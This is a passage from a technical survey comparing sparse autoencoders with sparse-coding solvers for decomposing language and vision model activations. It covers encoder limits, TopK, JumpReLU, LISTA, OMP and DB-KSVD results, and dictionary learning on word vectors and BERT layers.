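$$s_3 = 0.6\,s_1 + 0.8\,s_2$$

If an atom with score *s* appears at intensity *t*, the detector outputs ReLU(*ts* + *c*). For the detector to output zero for the first atom at every intensity, *s*₁ must be zero or negative, since a positive *s*₁ would make the output positive once *t* is large enough. The same is true of *s*₂. The constant *c* can't be positive either, or the detector would respond to very faint inputs. But then *s*₃ is also zero or negative, and the detector never responds to the third atom. Any ReLU detector that responds to the third atom must therefore also respond to the first or the second at some intensity.

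A threshold can still work if intensities don't vary much. In this example, one detector can respond to the third atom and ignore the other two as long as the strongest input is less than 1.4 times as strong as the weakest. How often real activations exceed such limits has to be measured. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem covers the general case.

### TopK and JumpReLU

Later SAEs changed how the encoder turns scores into coefficients. Researchers wanted sparsity without the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes.

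Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), trained TopK SAEs, which keep the *K* largest scores and set the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, with no λ to tune. On GPT-4 activations, with 128 active atoms per token, replacing the real activation with a TopK reconstruction harmed the model's predictions less than replacing it with a reconstruction from another kind of SAE with the same squared error. The researchers were less confident in these runs than in similar ones on the much smaller GPT-2. To revive dead atoms (those inactive for 10 million tokens), they added a small extra loss that trains these atoms to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

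TopK returns to the fixed number of active atoms that Arora and colleagues used for words, but chooses them with less computation. In the three-atom example, an encoder that uses plain inner products and *K* = 1 gives (0, 0, 1) for the first input and (0, 0, 2) for the doubled one, both exact. With *K* = 2, it also switches on the second atom, which has the second-highest score. K-SVD's greedy step would subtract the third atom's contribution before choosing another, and nothing would be left to explain. TopK ranks all the atoms by how well they match the original input, so it can choose two similar atoms that explain the same part of it.

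The fixed count also does more harm with activations than it did with words. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch, so that one token can use more atoms and another fewer. At the same average count, this reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. Arora and colleagues found no benefit from a variable limit, but they judged how well the atoms matched word senses, so both results could be right.

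Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, kept a threshold for each atom but removed the subtraction. Their JumpReLU function is

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

JumpReLU sets scores below a learned threshold θ to zero and passes higher scores through at full size. This let Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise L0, the number of active atoms, instead of the sum of the coefficients. A small change in a threshold usually leaves both the count and the output of the jump unchanged, so neither provides a useful gradient for learning the threshold. They therefore used straight-through estimators, which substitute an artificial gradient near the jump during training. JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B more accurately than TopK SAEs at a given level of sparsity.

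In the three-atom example, a threshold of 0.9 and plain inner products turn the first input into (0, 0, 1), which removes the shrinkage. The doubled input becomes (1.2, 1.6, 2), so all three atoms are active and the reconstruction is twice as long as it should be. A trained encoder would learn weights that avoid such a large error. But each JumpReLU detector still applies a threshold to a single linear score, so the argument about the third atom also applies to it.

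### Learned encoders before 2023

Researchers had been replacing solvers with encoders long before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, put both approaches into one objective:

$$\|x - Da\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1 + \gamma\,\|a - f(x)\|_2^2$$

The first two terms are ordinary sparse coding. The third penalises any difference between the code *a* and the prediction *f*(*x*) of a one-layer encoder. At γ = 0, the encoder doesn't affect the code, and the method is sparse coding. As γ grows without limit, the code has to equal the encoder's output, and the method becomes a sparse autoencoder. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used γ = 1. For each image patch, they started from the encoder's prediction, improved the code by gradient descent, and then updated the dictionary and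 the encoder to fit the improved code.

On this view, the SAE is one end of a range. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tried that end and report that it gave good features when the code was about as long as the input, but that an intermediate γ did better when the dictionary was highly overcomplete, as SAE dictionaries usually are. This is weak evidence about SAEs, because the paper gives no figures for the comparison and the features were for recognising objects in images.

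The same paper also reports results that favour encoders. The encoder was over 100 times faster than an exact solver, and its codes led to better object recognition. On video, its codes also changed less from one frame to the next than the solver's did. An exact solver can switch abruptly between two similar atoms when the input changes slightly, so the encoder is more stable, though less precise. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also expected joint training to favour atoms whose codes are easy to predict, as one would expect SAE training to do.

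Two years later, Gregor and LeCun criticised this kind of one-layer encoder because its units do not compete, as the three-atom example shows. For instance, two detectors for edges at nearly the same angle would both respond to an edge that matches only one of them.

Their remedy, learned ISTA (LISTA), keeps the structure of ISTA but stops after a fixed number of rounds. They trained the two matrices and the thresholds to make the final code as close as possible to the exact one, instead of calculating them from the dictionary. They tested this on image patches of 10 by 10 pixels, with a fixed dictionary of 100 or 400 atoms. The table gives the squared difference from the exact code.

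| Method | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer encoder with shrinkage | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 round | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 3 rounds | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| LISTA, 7 rounds | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| FISTA, 1 round | 21 | 22 |

In LISTA, a single learned round of mutual inhibition removes about half of the one-layer encoder's error. FISTA needs 18 rounds to reach the same error with a dictionary of 100 atoms, and 35 rounds with 400. LISTA can be faster because it only has to work for inputs like those in its training data, whereas FISTA works for any input. The diminishing returns with 400 atoms suggest that larger dictionaries are harder for LISTA, and SAE dictionaries are typically much larger than that.

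LISTA also needs exact codes to learn from, which a solver must first compute for the training data. An SAE learns without such targets, using only its reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, and it learns the dictionary at the same time. SAEs therefore take much less compute to train on billions of activations, but their training doesn't directly measure how far a code is from the best one.

Researchers also trained autoencoders on word vectors well before 2023. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained one with 1,000 atoms on 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors for 15,000 common words. Its encoder has the same form as the one Bricken and colleagues used, except that it caps coefficients at 1. Adding random noise to SPINE's input vectors during training made the codes 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

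SPINE's loss has three parts. One is the squared reconstruction error. Another, the average sparsity loss, limits how active each atom may be across the whole vocabulary:

$$\sum_h \max(0,\; \rho_h - 0.15)^2$$

Here ρ is the average coefficient of atom *h* over all words, so there is no penalty until that average exceeds 0.15. An atom could stay within this limit while being weakly active for every word, so the codes would not be sparse. The partial sparsity loss discourages this by adding *z*(1 − *z*) for every coefficient *z*. This term is zero when *z* is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when *z* is 0.5, so it pushes each coefficient toward 0 or 1. At a similar reconstruction error, the partial sparsity loss made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec.

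Subramanian and colleagues also tried the L1 penalty that Bricken and colleagues would later use, and rejected it. To get equally coherent groups of words, they had to set the penalty so high that reconstruction suffered. They also objected that L1 measures only total activation, so the penalty is the same whether one atom is active for every word and another for none, or each is active for half the words. SAE researchers moved away from L1 in 2024 mainly for a different reason, shrinkage.

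*xSense* (2018), a successor to SPINE, used a similar autoencoder on word vectors to separate the senses of words. It noted that the decoder weights played the same role as Arora and colleagues' atoms.

In SPINE's human tests, people found its atoms easier to interpret than those of Faruqui and colleagues. Subramanian and colleagues credit the "expressiveness" of a neural autoencoder compared with linear matrix factorisation. Six years later, Bricken and colleagues chose the same kind of encoder, but because it was weaker than a solver. They are right that it is weaker, since both methods rebuild vectors linearly and a solver's code is a nonlinear function of its input that a one-layer encoder can only approximate. SPINE's advantage more likely came from its loss and tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose their settings with an automatic measure of how well each atom's top words fit together,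 while Faruqui and colleagues had tuned theirs for word similarity. The comparison also gave the older method 1,000 atoms, where Faruqui and colleagues had chosen 3,000 for GloVe.

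## What a learned encoder loses

O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-layer encoder, whatever weights it learns, gets some codes wrong that a solver could recover exactly. The proof doesn't show how large the error is, so they and several other groups have tried to measure it.

### Why some error is unavoidable

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Every vector is an exact sum of atoms, *x* = *Da*, with no error term.
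- The dictionary is overcomplete, with *m* atoms in *n* dimensions and *m* > *n*.
- At most *k* atoms are active in any vector, *k* is at least 2, and any combination of *k* atoms can occur.
- A solver could recover the codes. For this, *n* has to be at least *k* log(*m*/*k*), and small groups of atoms have to be nearly perpendicular (the restricted isometry property).
- The encoder multiplies the vector by one matrix and then applies ReLU.

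Under these assumptions, no choice of weights gives the right code for every vector. The proof is simplest when all coefficients are positive. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the score that the detector for atom *j* gives to one unit of atom *i* alone. Each detector must give its own atom a score of 1 (*s*ⱼⱼ = 1) and every other atom a score of zero or less (*s*ᵢⱼ ≤ 0), which ReLU turns into zero.

Now take a vector that contains one unit of atom *i* and one unit of atom *j*. Scores are linear, so the detector for atom *j* adds up the two separate scores, and the right answer is still 1:

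$$s_{jj} + s_{ij} = 1 + s_{ij} = 1$$

So *s*ᵢⱼ must be exactly zero, as must the score for every other pair. The table of scores is then the *m*-by-*m* identity matrix, which has rank *m*. But the encoder computes its scores from vectors of only *n* numbers, so the table's rank can't exceed *n*. Since *m* is larger than *n*, no such encoder exists.

Three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, illustrate the problem. The first atom's detector would have to be perpendicular to the other two atoms, which point in different directions, so all its weights would be zero and it would never respond. An encoder that uses plain inner products recovers each atom correctly when it appears alone. But given one unit each of the first and second atoms, it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0), half the correct amounts. Given three units of the first and one of the second, it returns (2.5, 0, 0) instead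 of (3, 1, 0), missing the second atom entirely. In the earlier three-atom example, the detector failed because its atom lay between the other two, but the theorem doesn't require that arrangement.

The proof leaves out the constant that most encoders add to each score, but O'Neill and colleagues note that the result still holds with one. The constant adds the same amount to the score for a faint input as to the score for a strong one, so the encoder can't get both right unless the constant is zero. The same reasoning rules out a perfect TopK or JumpReLU encoder, since neither changes the scores it keeps. They left measuring the gap for those two to later work.

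O'Neill and colleagues discuss two proofs by other researchers, from 2018 and 2019, that ReLU autoencoders can recover sparse codes. They explain that these proofs are compatible with the theorem because they address an easier problem. The proofs assume that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary and that the codes are drawn at random from a known kind of distribution. They show that the encoder will probably find the right atoms, or come close to the right code. The theorem concerns recovering the exact code for every allowed vector. An encoder can therefore succeed on most vectors and still fail by the theorem's standard, as the one that returned (0.5, 0.5, 0) did.

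The theorem also covers only single-layer encoders. An encoder with several layers, such as the 2010 learned version of ISTA, can use later layers to correct the scores from earlier ones, so the limit on rank doesn't apply to it.

### Tests where the true codes are known

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap directly using artificial data. They built a dictionary of 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and made each vector by adding three atoms in random amounts. They matched each true atom to a learned one and averaged the correlations between the true and recovered coefficients, so a perfect method would score 1.

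In one experiment, encoders were trained directly on the true codes. The dictionary played no part, so any shortfall had to come from the encoder. The SAE encoder levelled off about 0.1 below a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a hidden layer of 1,024 units. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 atoms, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions.

In another experiment, the encoding methods were given the true dictionary but not the codes. MLP encoders again beat the SAE encoder, by nearly 10%. A solver that started from the SAE's codes and improved them by gradient descent did best.

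Normally, a method has to learn both the dictionary and the codes. When both were learned, sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the SAE did, using about as much computation as one of the MLPs. Running a solver on the trained SAE's dictionary barely helped. That dictionary was about 10% worse than the one from sparse coding, so the encoder's mistakes during training had apparently affected the atoms too. If so, replacing the encoder after training can recover only part of what was lost.

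Sparse coding kept its lead in almost every combination of sizes that O'Neill and colleagues tried, and the lead was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts recovery is possible. It shrank when some atoms were far more common than others, which is closer to real language. Every vector in their data had the same number of active atoms, and the atoms occurred independently of each other. Real activations probably have neither property.

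### Three ways of coding GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model. The activations came from the residual stream at layer 9, had 768 numbers each, and covered 406 million tokens of web text. The first dictionary used the usual SAE encoder. The second used an MLP encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units and about 11 times as many weights as the SAE encoder. The third used 100 steps of the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), an iterative solver in which active atoms suppress similar ones.

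GPT-4o wrote a label for each of 500 randomly chosen atoms from each method. A second copy of GPT-4o used the label to predict which texts would activate the atom, and its predictions were scored by F1, where 1 means no mistakes.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Active atoms per token | Dead atoms | Median label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
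| LCA solver | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The solver had the highest error, but it used about half as many atoms per token as the SAE, and sparser codes usually reconstruct less accurately. A fair comparison would measure each method's error at the same number of active atoms.

There is also good evidence that the solver hadn't finished. With an L1 penalty, the best code normally has no more non-zero coefficients than the vector has dimensions, so at least 16,128 of the 16,896 coefficients should have been exactly zero. None was, and the figure of 18.6 comes from ignoring coefficients below 0.00001. Yun and colleagues gave FISTA ten times as many steps.

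O'Neill and colleagues used the same learning rate and penalty for all three methods, and they say they hadn't optimised their LCA implementation for an experiment of this size. They think poor training probably explains LCA's low label score. On the artificial data, a standard solver from a software library had already outperformed their own version of sparse coding. The GPT-2 experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against solvers.

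The MLP encoder had about 10% less error than the SAE while using 13% fewer atoms per token, and GPT-4o's labels predicted its atoms' activations much better. This stronger encoder didn't produce the uninterpretable features that people often worry about. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretable atoms don't require a simple encoder.

That conclusion seems right for this model and this measure, but the measure has a known weakness. An atom that responds to a single word has activity that is easy to predict, and two of the three labels that O'Neill and colleagues print for MLP atoms are about the words "to" and "than". Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 when they decomposed a transformer with random weights. Its atoms got a higher median score from automated interpretation than those of the trained model, because so many responded to only one token. O'Neill and colleagues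 don't say how many of their MLP atoms are like this, and they leave open why the MLP has an advantage.

The MLP result doesn't show that solvers would do well, because an MLP still computes each code in one pass. A good label describes when an atom is active, but it doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses that atom.

### Bringing solvers back

A way to use a solver that takes less compute is to train an SAE as usual, keep its dictionary, and replace only the encoder with the solver. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was the first to do this, in 2024, according to *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*. The team called it inference-time optimisation. Its solver, gradient pursuit, picks atoms greedily, as KSVD does, and after each pick adjusts the amounts of all the atoms chosen so far.

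With the same number of active atoms, the solver's reconstructions did less harm to the language model's predictions than the encoder's. A dictionary trained with about 99 active atoms per token worked best, even when the solver was allowed far fewer. For one atom, the two methods' coefficients agreed closely where the atom was strongly active and hardly at all where it was weakly active. Nobody knew whether the weak activations were real or mostly noise, so it was unclear which method was right about them. For a few atoms checked by hand, the solver's activations were about as easy to interpret as the encoder's.

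In 2025, Costa and colleagues developed further versions of matching pursuit, the greedy method behind gradient pursuit, for SAEs. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) presents a lighter alternative that uses matching pursuit to express an activation as a sparse combination of other activations from the model.

#### KSVD at a larger scale

Valentin and colleagues trained the dictionary without an encoder. They estimated that an ordinary implementation of KSVD would have taken over 30 days to learn 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million activations. Their version, DB-KSVD, took about 8 minutes.

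The dictionary update usually takes most of KSVD's running time, so most of the saving comes from speeding it up. DB-KSVD updates many atoms at once instead of one by one, and for each atom it computes only the single direction it needs instead of a full singular value decomposition. It also chooses atoms faster. Matching pursuit normally compares every atom with what is left of the vector after each choice. Valentin and colleagues instead compute the overlap between each pair of atoms in advance. After choosing an atom, the solver uses these overlaps to lower the scores of similar atoms, so it doesn't need to multiply matrices inside the loop.

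They tested the dictionaries on activations from Gemma-2-2B with SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. In a Stanford blog post, they describe DB-KSVD as competitive on all six metrics, but in their paper they make an exception for automated interpretation, where it scored lower. On the other five, the 4,096-atom dictionaries beat SAEs with an ordinary ReLU encoder in all but one case and were about as good as newer SAEs.

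Valentin and colleagues suspect that near-duplicate atoms caused the low interpretation scores. Many of DB-KSVD's atoms had a partner that pointed in almost the same direction, especially when few atoms were allowed to be active per token. This would make labelling harder, because the solver can use either atom of such a pair and no one could predict from a label which one it will use. They then fitted a small group of atoms first, and fitted each later group to what the earlier groups left unexplained. This reduced the duplication and raised the interpretation scores for 4,096 atoms, though not by much for 16,384.

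They also compared dictionaries on DINOv2, a vision model. They trained one dictionary with DB-KSVD and another as a TopK SAE, then used matching pursuit to compute the codes for both, so that only the dictionaries differed. With 32 active atoms per image, on the larger of two DINOv2 models, DB-KSVD's dictionary explained 82% of the variance and the SAE's explained 79%. But the SAE's atoms matched image categories better. A classifier that used only the single best atom for each category was 93% accurate with the SAE's dictionary and 89% accurate with DB-KSVD's.

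The more accurate dictionary therefore had less convenient atoms, possibly because DB-KSVD allows negative coefficients. About half of its coefficients were negative, compared with about 5% for the SAE. An atom whose coefficient can be positive or negative may combine two unrelated things. Since the methods differ in both their treatment of signs and their training, this experiment can't show that the solver itself was responsible.

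#### How large the gap is in real models

The clearest measurements of the gap come from *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper mainly about saving memory. Each atom in an expander SAE is non-zero in only a few coordinates, as few as 7 of 2,048. The solver is orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which recalculates the best amounts for all the chosen atoms each time it adds one.

For comparison, the paper includes an ordinary SAE with 4,096 atoms, trained on 512-dimensional activations from Pythia-70M, a small open model. Replacing the SAE's encoder with OMP, while keeping the same dictionary and 64 active atoms, lowered the relative reconstruction error by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270.

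For larger models, the paper reports a score for how well the model still predicts text when a reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as with the real activation, and 0 means they are no better than with a vector of zeros.

| Model | Dictionary | Encoder | OMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16,384 expander atoms | 0.828 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 240 ordinary atoms | 0.906 | 0.909 |
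| Llama-3.2-1B | 16,384 expander atoms | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 240 ordinary atoms | 0.767 | 0.772 |

The solver helped the large dictionaries much more than the small ones, which fits the theorem. With 240 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, the small dictionaries are far from overcomplete, so a linear encoder can easily separate the atoms. The expander SAEs also have tied encoders, whose weights can't be adjusted to respond less to similar atoms. This probably explains part of their gap, so these figures may overstate the loss in an ordinary SAE of the same size.

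The paper attributes most of the large-model gap to the encoder, but the encoder's share depends on the dictionary used for comparison. A full-sized ordinary SAE scored 0.983 on Qwen and 0.958 on Llama, and OMP recovered about half of the expander SAE's shortfall from those scores on Qwen and a third on Llama. OMP recovered nearly all of the difference between a less extreme expander SAE, with 30 non-zero values per atom, and the 240 ordinary atoms that take up the same amount of memory.

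A solver's codes could be better because it chooses better atoms or because it calculates better amounts. A speed test on Pythia-70M helps to separate the two effects. When OMP chose all 64 atoms at once by how well they matched the original vector, much as the encoder does, and then calculated the best amounts, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.546. When it chose them one at a time, accounting for what earlier atoms had explained, the error fell to 0.458. Better amounts therefore account for only about a fifth of the improvement, and better choices for the rest. Google DeepMind's team similarly found that recalculating the amounts for the encoder's chosen atoms didn't match a full solver. If this holds more widely, SAE codes often list the wrong atoms, which matters more to someone reading the codes than slightly wrong amounts.

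OMP is still slow. The speeds given earlier, 1.8 million tokens a second for the encoder and 13,000 for OMP, were measured on one graphics card with the sparsest expander atoms, which suit OMP best. With the ordinary SAE, the encoder coded 2.2 million tokens a second and OMP 207. At those speeds, the encoder would take about an hour to code the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, and OMP would take about 15 months. With the expander atoms, OMP would take about a week.

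One compromise is to have OMP choose four atoms per round instead of one, which made it four times faster on the expander SAE but raised the error from 0.458 to 0.465. The paper recommends the encoder for live use and OMP for offline analysis of the most compressed dictionaries.

#### Problems that a solver would share

Even a perfect solver would not correct faults in the objective. Mencattini and colleagues found that SAEs trained on vision models often split one visual concept across several atoms, so an atom for grass may be inactive on some patches of a lawn. They attribute this to two features of the objective. With a fixed number of active atoms, the most accurate dictionary may have atoms that mix several meanings. The objective also treats neighbouring patches of an image as unrelated. When they added a term that rewards agreement between neighbours, the atoms matched concepts better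 but the reconstructions got worse.

### Can a solver be too strong?

Bricken and colleagues worried that a solver might find features that the network itself can't access. If so, a solver's reconstructions should be closer to the original activations than an encoder's, without improving the network's predictions much, because later layers can't use the extra detail. Removing an atom that only the solver finds should also affect the network less than removing one that the encoder finds too.

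The results so far go against the first prediction. OMP improved the predictions of both Qwen and Llama for every dictionary in the comparison, gradient pursuit also improved model predictions in Google DeepMind's tests, and DB-KSVD beat ordinary ReLU SAEs on this measure. Later layers therefore use at least some of the information that the solvers add.

The worry remains, though, because later layers receive only the reconstructed vector, not the code. Two different codes can produce the same vector, as in the earlier example with horizontal, vertical and diagonal atoms. The network would then make the same predictions with either code, even if it always processes the horizontal and vertical parts separately. A solver could therefore produce excellent reconstructions from atoms that don't correspond to anything the network uses.

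The second prediction is more relevant, and Bricken and colleagues' method could test it. To measure an atom's effect, they subtract its contribution from the activation, run the rest of the model, and record how the model's predictions change. Someone could do this with one dictionary and two codes for each token, one from the encoder and one from a solver, and compare the effects of the atoms that appear in only one code. The test would have to match atoms by the size of their contributions, since removing a larger contribution will usually have a larger effect.

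O'Neill and colleagues and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* compare errors, predictions and labels instead. Valentin and colleagues come somewhat closer to testing control of a model, because two of their benchmark metrics involve changing selected atoms to see whether one property changes without disturbing others. DB-KSVD did about as well as SAEs on these metrics, so its atoms are of some use for controlling a model. But the metrics score whole dictionaries and don't separately test the atoms that only a solver would find.

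Valentin and colleagues quote both of Bricken and colleagues' reasons for choosing SAEs, but they directly answer only the one about scale. The other reason is that a stronger method might find features the network itself can't access. O'Neill and colleagues respond to this concern by arguing that activations result from many rounds of computation. That is a reasonable point about how the network produces activations, but the concern is about what the next layer can read from them. That layer reads an activation in a single step, however much computation produced it.

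How much this matters probably depends on the layer. An activation in the middle of a deep network has dozens of layers ahead of it, and they could separate two similar atoms gradually, much as an iterative solver does. Near the end of the network, few layers remain to do this. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the computation after the MLP activations is almost entirely linear, so every direction in the activation affects the output and no later layer has to detect anything. Their worry applies better to the deeper models that researchers decomposed afterwards.

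A weak encoder also gives less protection than the argument suggests. Bricken and colleagues used an SAE when they found single-token atoms in the random transformer, which had learned nothing. They took this as a sign that dictionary learning may pick up the features of the text instead of the model's representations. They feared much the same failure from solvers, so researchers need to check the effects of atoms whichever method they use.

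Bricken and colleagues also complained that the classic methods had "significant issues with overfitting", meaning that they fitted the training data in ways that didn't carry over to new data. The paper gives no figures and doesn't name the methods. The problem may have appeared in the team's early experiments, which compared traditional dictionary learning with SAEs on toy problems and on small models trained to recognise handwritten digits. A dictionary can overfit if it has many atoms and few examples to learn from, but this is less likely with millions of activations. Valentin and colleagues checked DB-KSVD's reconstructions on held-out activations throughout training, and saw little further improvement after about 1.3 million examples.

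## What is decomposed and what the code is used for

Most earlier researchers decomposed one vector per word, while SAE researchers decompose one vector per token in its context, so even the same solver would find different atoms in the two sets of vectors. The type of vector also limits how the codes can be used, since only an activation goes on to affect a model's predictions.

### Several senses in one vector

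A static vector has to cover every use of a word, and Arora and colleagues worked out how it does so. They argue that the vector of an ambiguous word is close to a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have if each sense were a separate word. For two senses that occur *f*₁ and *f*₂ times in the training text:

$$v_{\text{word}} \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_2$$

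The argument starts from a model of text in which a topic, represented by a vector, drifts slowly through the text, and the most likely words at each point are those whose vectors point in a similar direction to the topic vector. Under this model, a word's vector is a linear transformation of the average of its contexts' vectors, and the transformation is the same for all words. Suppose that 70% of the contexts of "tie" are about sport and 30% are about clothes. The overall average is then 0.7 times the sport average plus 0.3 times the clothing average, and the linear transformation keeps those proportions.

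To test this, they picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word, and compared the made-up word's trained vector with the predicted average. For GloVe vectors, the cosine similarity was 0.91 with 10 pairs and 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. Unrelated vectors in 300 dimensions would score close to 0. They also tested real senses, building a vector for each one from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a lexical database. The similarity between a word's vector and the nearest combination of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the type of word vector.

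Knowing that a vector is an average doesn't reveal its parts, because infinitely many sets of vectors have the same average. Sparse coding narrows the choice by using the same set of about 2,000 atoms for the whole vocabulary, so the clothing sense of "tie" has to share an atom with "trousers" and "blouse". The five atoms for "spring" cover dates and months, car suspension, flowers, creeks and the weather. Under the formula, a sense that accounts for 2% of a word's uses gets a weight of 0.02, so a code with only five atoms will probably miss it.

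Arora and colleagues checked the senses with a test they called a police lineup, which used 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses, each described by eight related words. The algorithm received a word and 20 candidate senses, most of which belonged to other words, and had to pick out the true ones. When it picked four, 65% of its picks were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who weren't native speakers of English did about as well. The algorithm's results don't come from the atoms alone, because it also used the word's full vector. Two thousand atoms are too coarse to cover every sense of every word.

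A list of atoms gives the senses a word can have, but not the sense it has in a particular sentence. To find that, the researchers had to bring the context back in. For an atom *a*, a word *w* and a context *c*, they used

$$p(a \mid w, c) \propto \frac{p(a \mid w)\,p(a \mid c)}{p(a)}$$

The first factor in the numerator comes from the word's code, and the second from how well the atom matches the surrounding words. On a standard task of grouping sentences by the sense of a word, this method did about as well as earlier ones, some of which trained a separate vector for every sense. A transformer does something similar in its normal operation, so an activation already combines the word with its context before anyone decomposes it.

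### One dictionary for all of BERT's layers

Yun and colleagues used sparse coding to see where in BERT this happens. They froze BERT base and fitted one dictionary to the activations of all its layers. To keep frequent words from dominating, they weighted each activation by 1/√*f* in the dictionary update, where *f* is its token's frequency. An occurrence of a word that is 100 times as common therefore gets a tenth of the weight. A table of static vectors doesn't need this correction because it has one row per word.

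The layers share a dictionary, so you can follow one atom through the network. For each atom and layer, Yun and colleagues averaged the 1,000 largest coefficients to get an importance score. These scores form smooth curves when plotted against depth. Atoms that peak in the early layers and then slowly fade mostly represent one meaning of one word, while those that peak after layer 6 mostly represent patterns in phrases, sentences or longer stretches of text. The same plot for BERT's raw coordinates shows no clear pattern.

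Their best example is an atom for the verb "left", as in "the church left". Among the input embeddings (layer 0), the atom's strongest examples include several senses of the word, such as "left wing" and "left hand". By layer 2 most of them are the verb, and by layer 4 all of them are. The researchers measured this on sentences containing "left" from the Brown corpus, in which people have labelled every word's part of speech. At layer 0, the atom's average coefficient was the same for the verb as for other uses. At layer 4, the coefficients for the two groups hardly overlapped.

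They then trained a logistic regression to recognise the verb from that one coefficient, and compared it with two ordinary part-of-speech taggers.

| Classifier | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT base, fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| One atom at layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

This is an impressive result for a single number, but the comparison favors the atom. The taggers had to learn to label every word, while the regression only had to label "left". Yun and colleagues also chose an atom whose top examples were already about leaving. Their comparison doesn't include a linear classifier trained on all 768 numbers of the same activation, which would be a closer test.

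Other atoms emerge later. For ten of them, the researchers counted how many of the 200 strongest examples at each layer fitted the label they had given the atom. Four of the ten show the range:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lists of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
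| Unit conversion in brackets, as in "56 inches (140 cm)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |

At layers 4 and 6, the atom for unit conversions responds to brackets and numbers in general, so BERT seems to build the pattern from simpler parts. The percentages cover only each atom's strongest examples, so they don't show what its weaker activations mean.

Yun and colleagues also edited sentences to see how this affected an atom's coefficient. One atom seemed to detect several adjectives in a row, and one of its strongest examples was a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They varied this sentence and recorded the atom's coefficient at layer 8.

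| Sentence | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| A new sentence praising a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| Most of the adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "smooth" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Most of the adjectives replaced by an "unknown" marker | 5.3 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

They took these results as support for their label, but a slightly different one, "opinions in a review," would explain both. Keeping a full list of adjectives but making them neutral lowered the coefficient more than removing most of the adjectives did. If the atom represented strings of adjectives, removing most of them should have lowered it more. Most of the examples they print for this atom do come from reviews.

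For patterns that span a long text, they used LIME, a general method for explaining a model's output. LIME hides random tokens, recomputes the atom's coefficient each time, and fits a linear regression to estimate how much each token contributes. This helped them identify an atom at layer 10 that seems to respond to repetition, whatever the repeated words are. One of its top examples contains the phrase "can't get you out of my head" twice, and another repeats a phrase about airline passengers three times. Another atom responds to the opening of a biography, and LIME gave high weights to the name, birth date, family and career.

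Earlier researchers decomposed activations as well as static word vectors. Yun and colleagues decomposed BERT's residual stream in 2021, though they called its vectors contextualized word embeddings. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP activations, while Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, one layer at a time. The models differ in the context they use. BERT uses the words on both sides of a token, so its activation for "left" can depend on what comes next. Most SAE research uses models that predict the next token from only the text before it, so they often have less context for resolving an ambiguous word.

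### Atoms that change direction between layers

SAE researchers returned to the idea of a shared dictionary in 2024. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that reads from several layers at once and reconstructs all of them. They credit Yun and colleagues with being the first, as far as they know, to track features across layers without choosing the features in advance. The two methods define "the same feature" differently. Leaving out constants and errors, the models for layer *l* are

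$$x^{(l)} \approx D\,a^{(l)} \;\;\text{(Yun and colleagues)}, \qquad x^{(l)} \approx D^{(l)}\,a \;\;\text{(crosscoder)}$$

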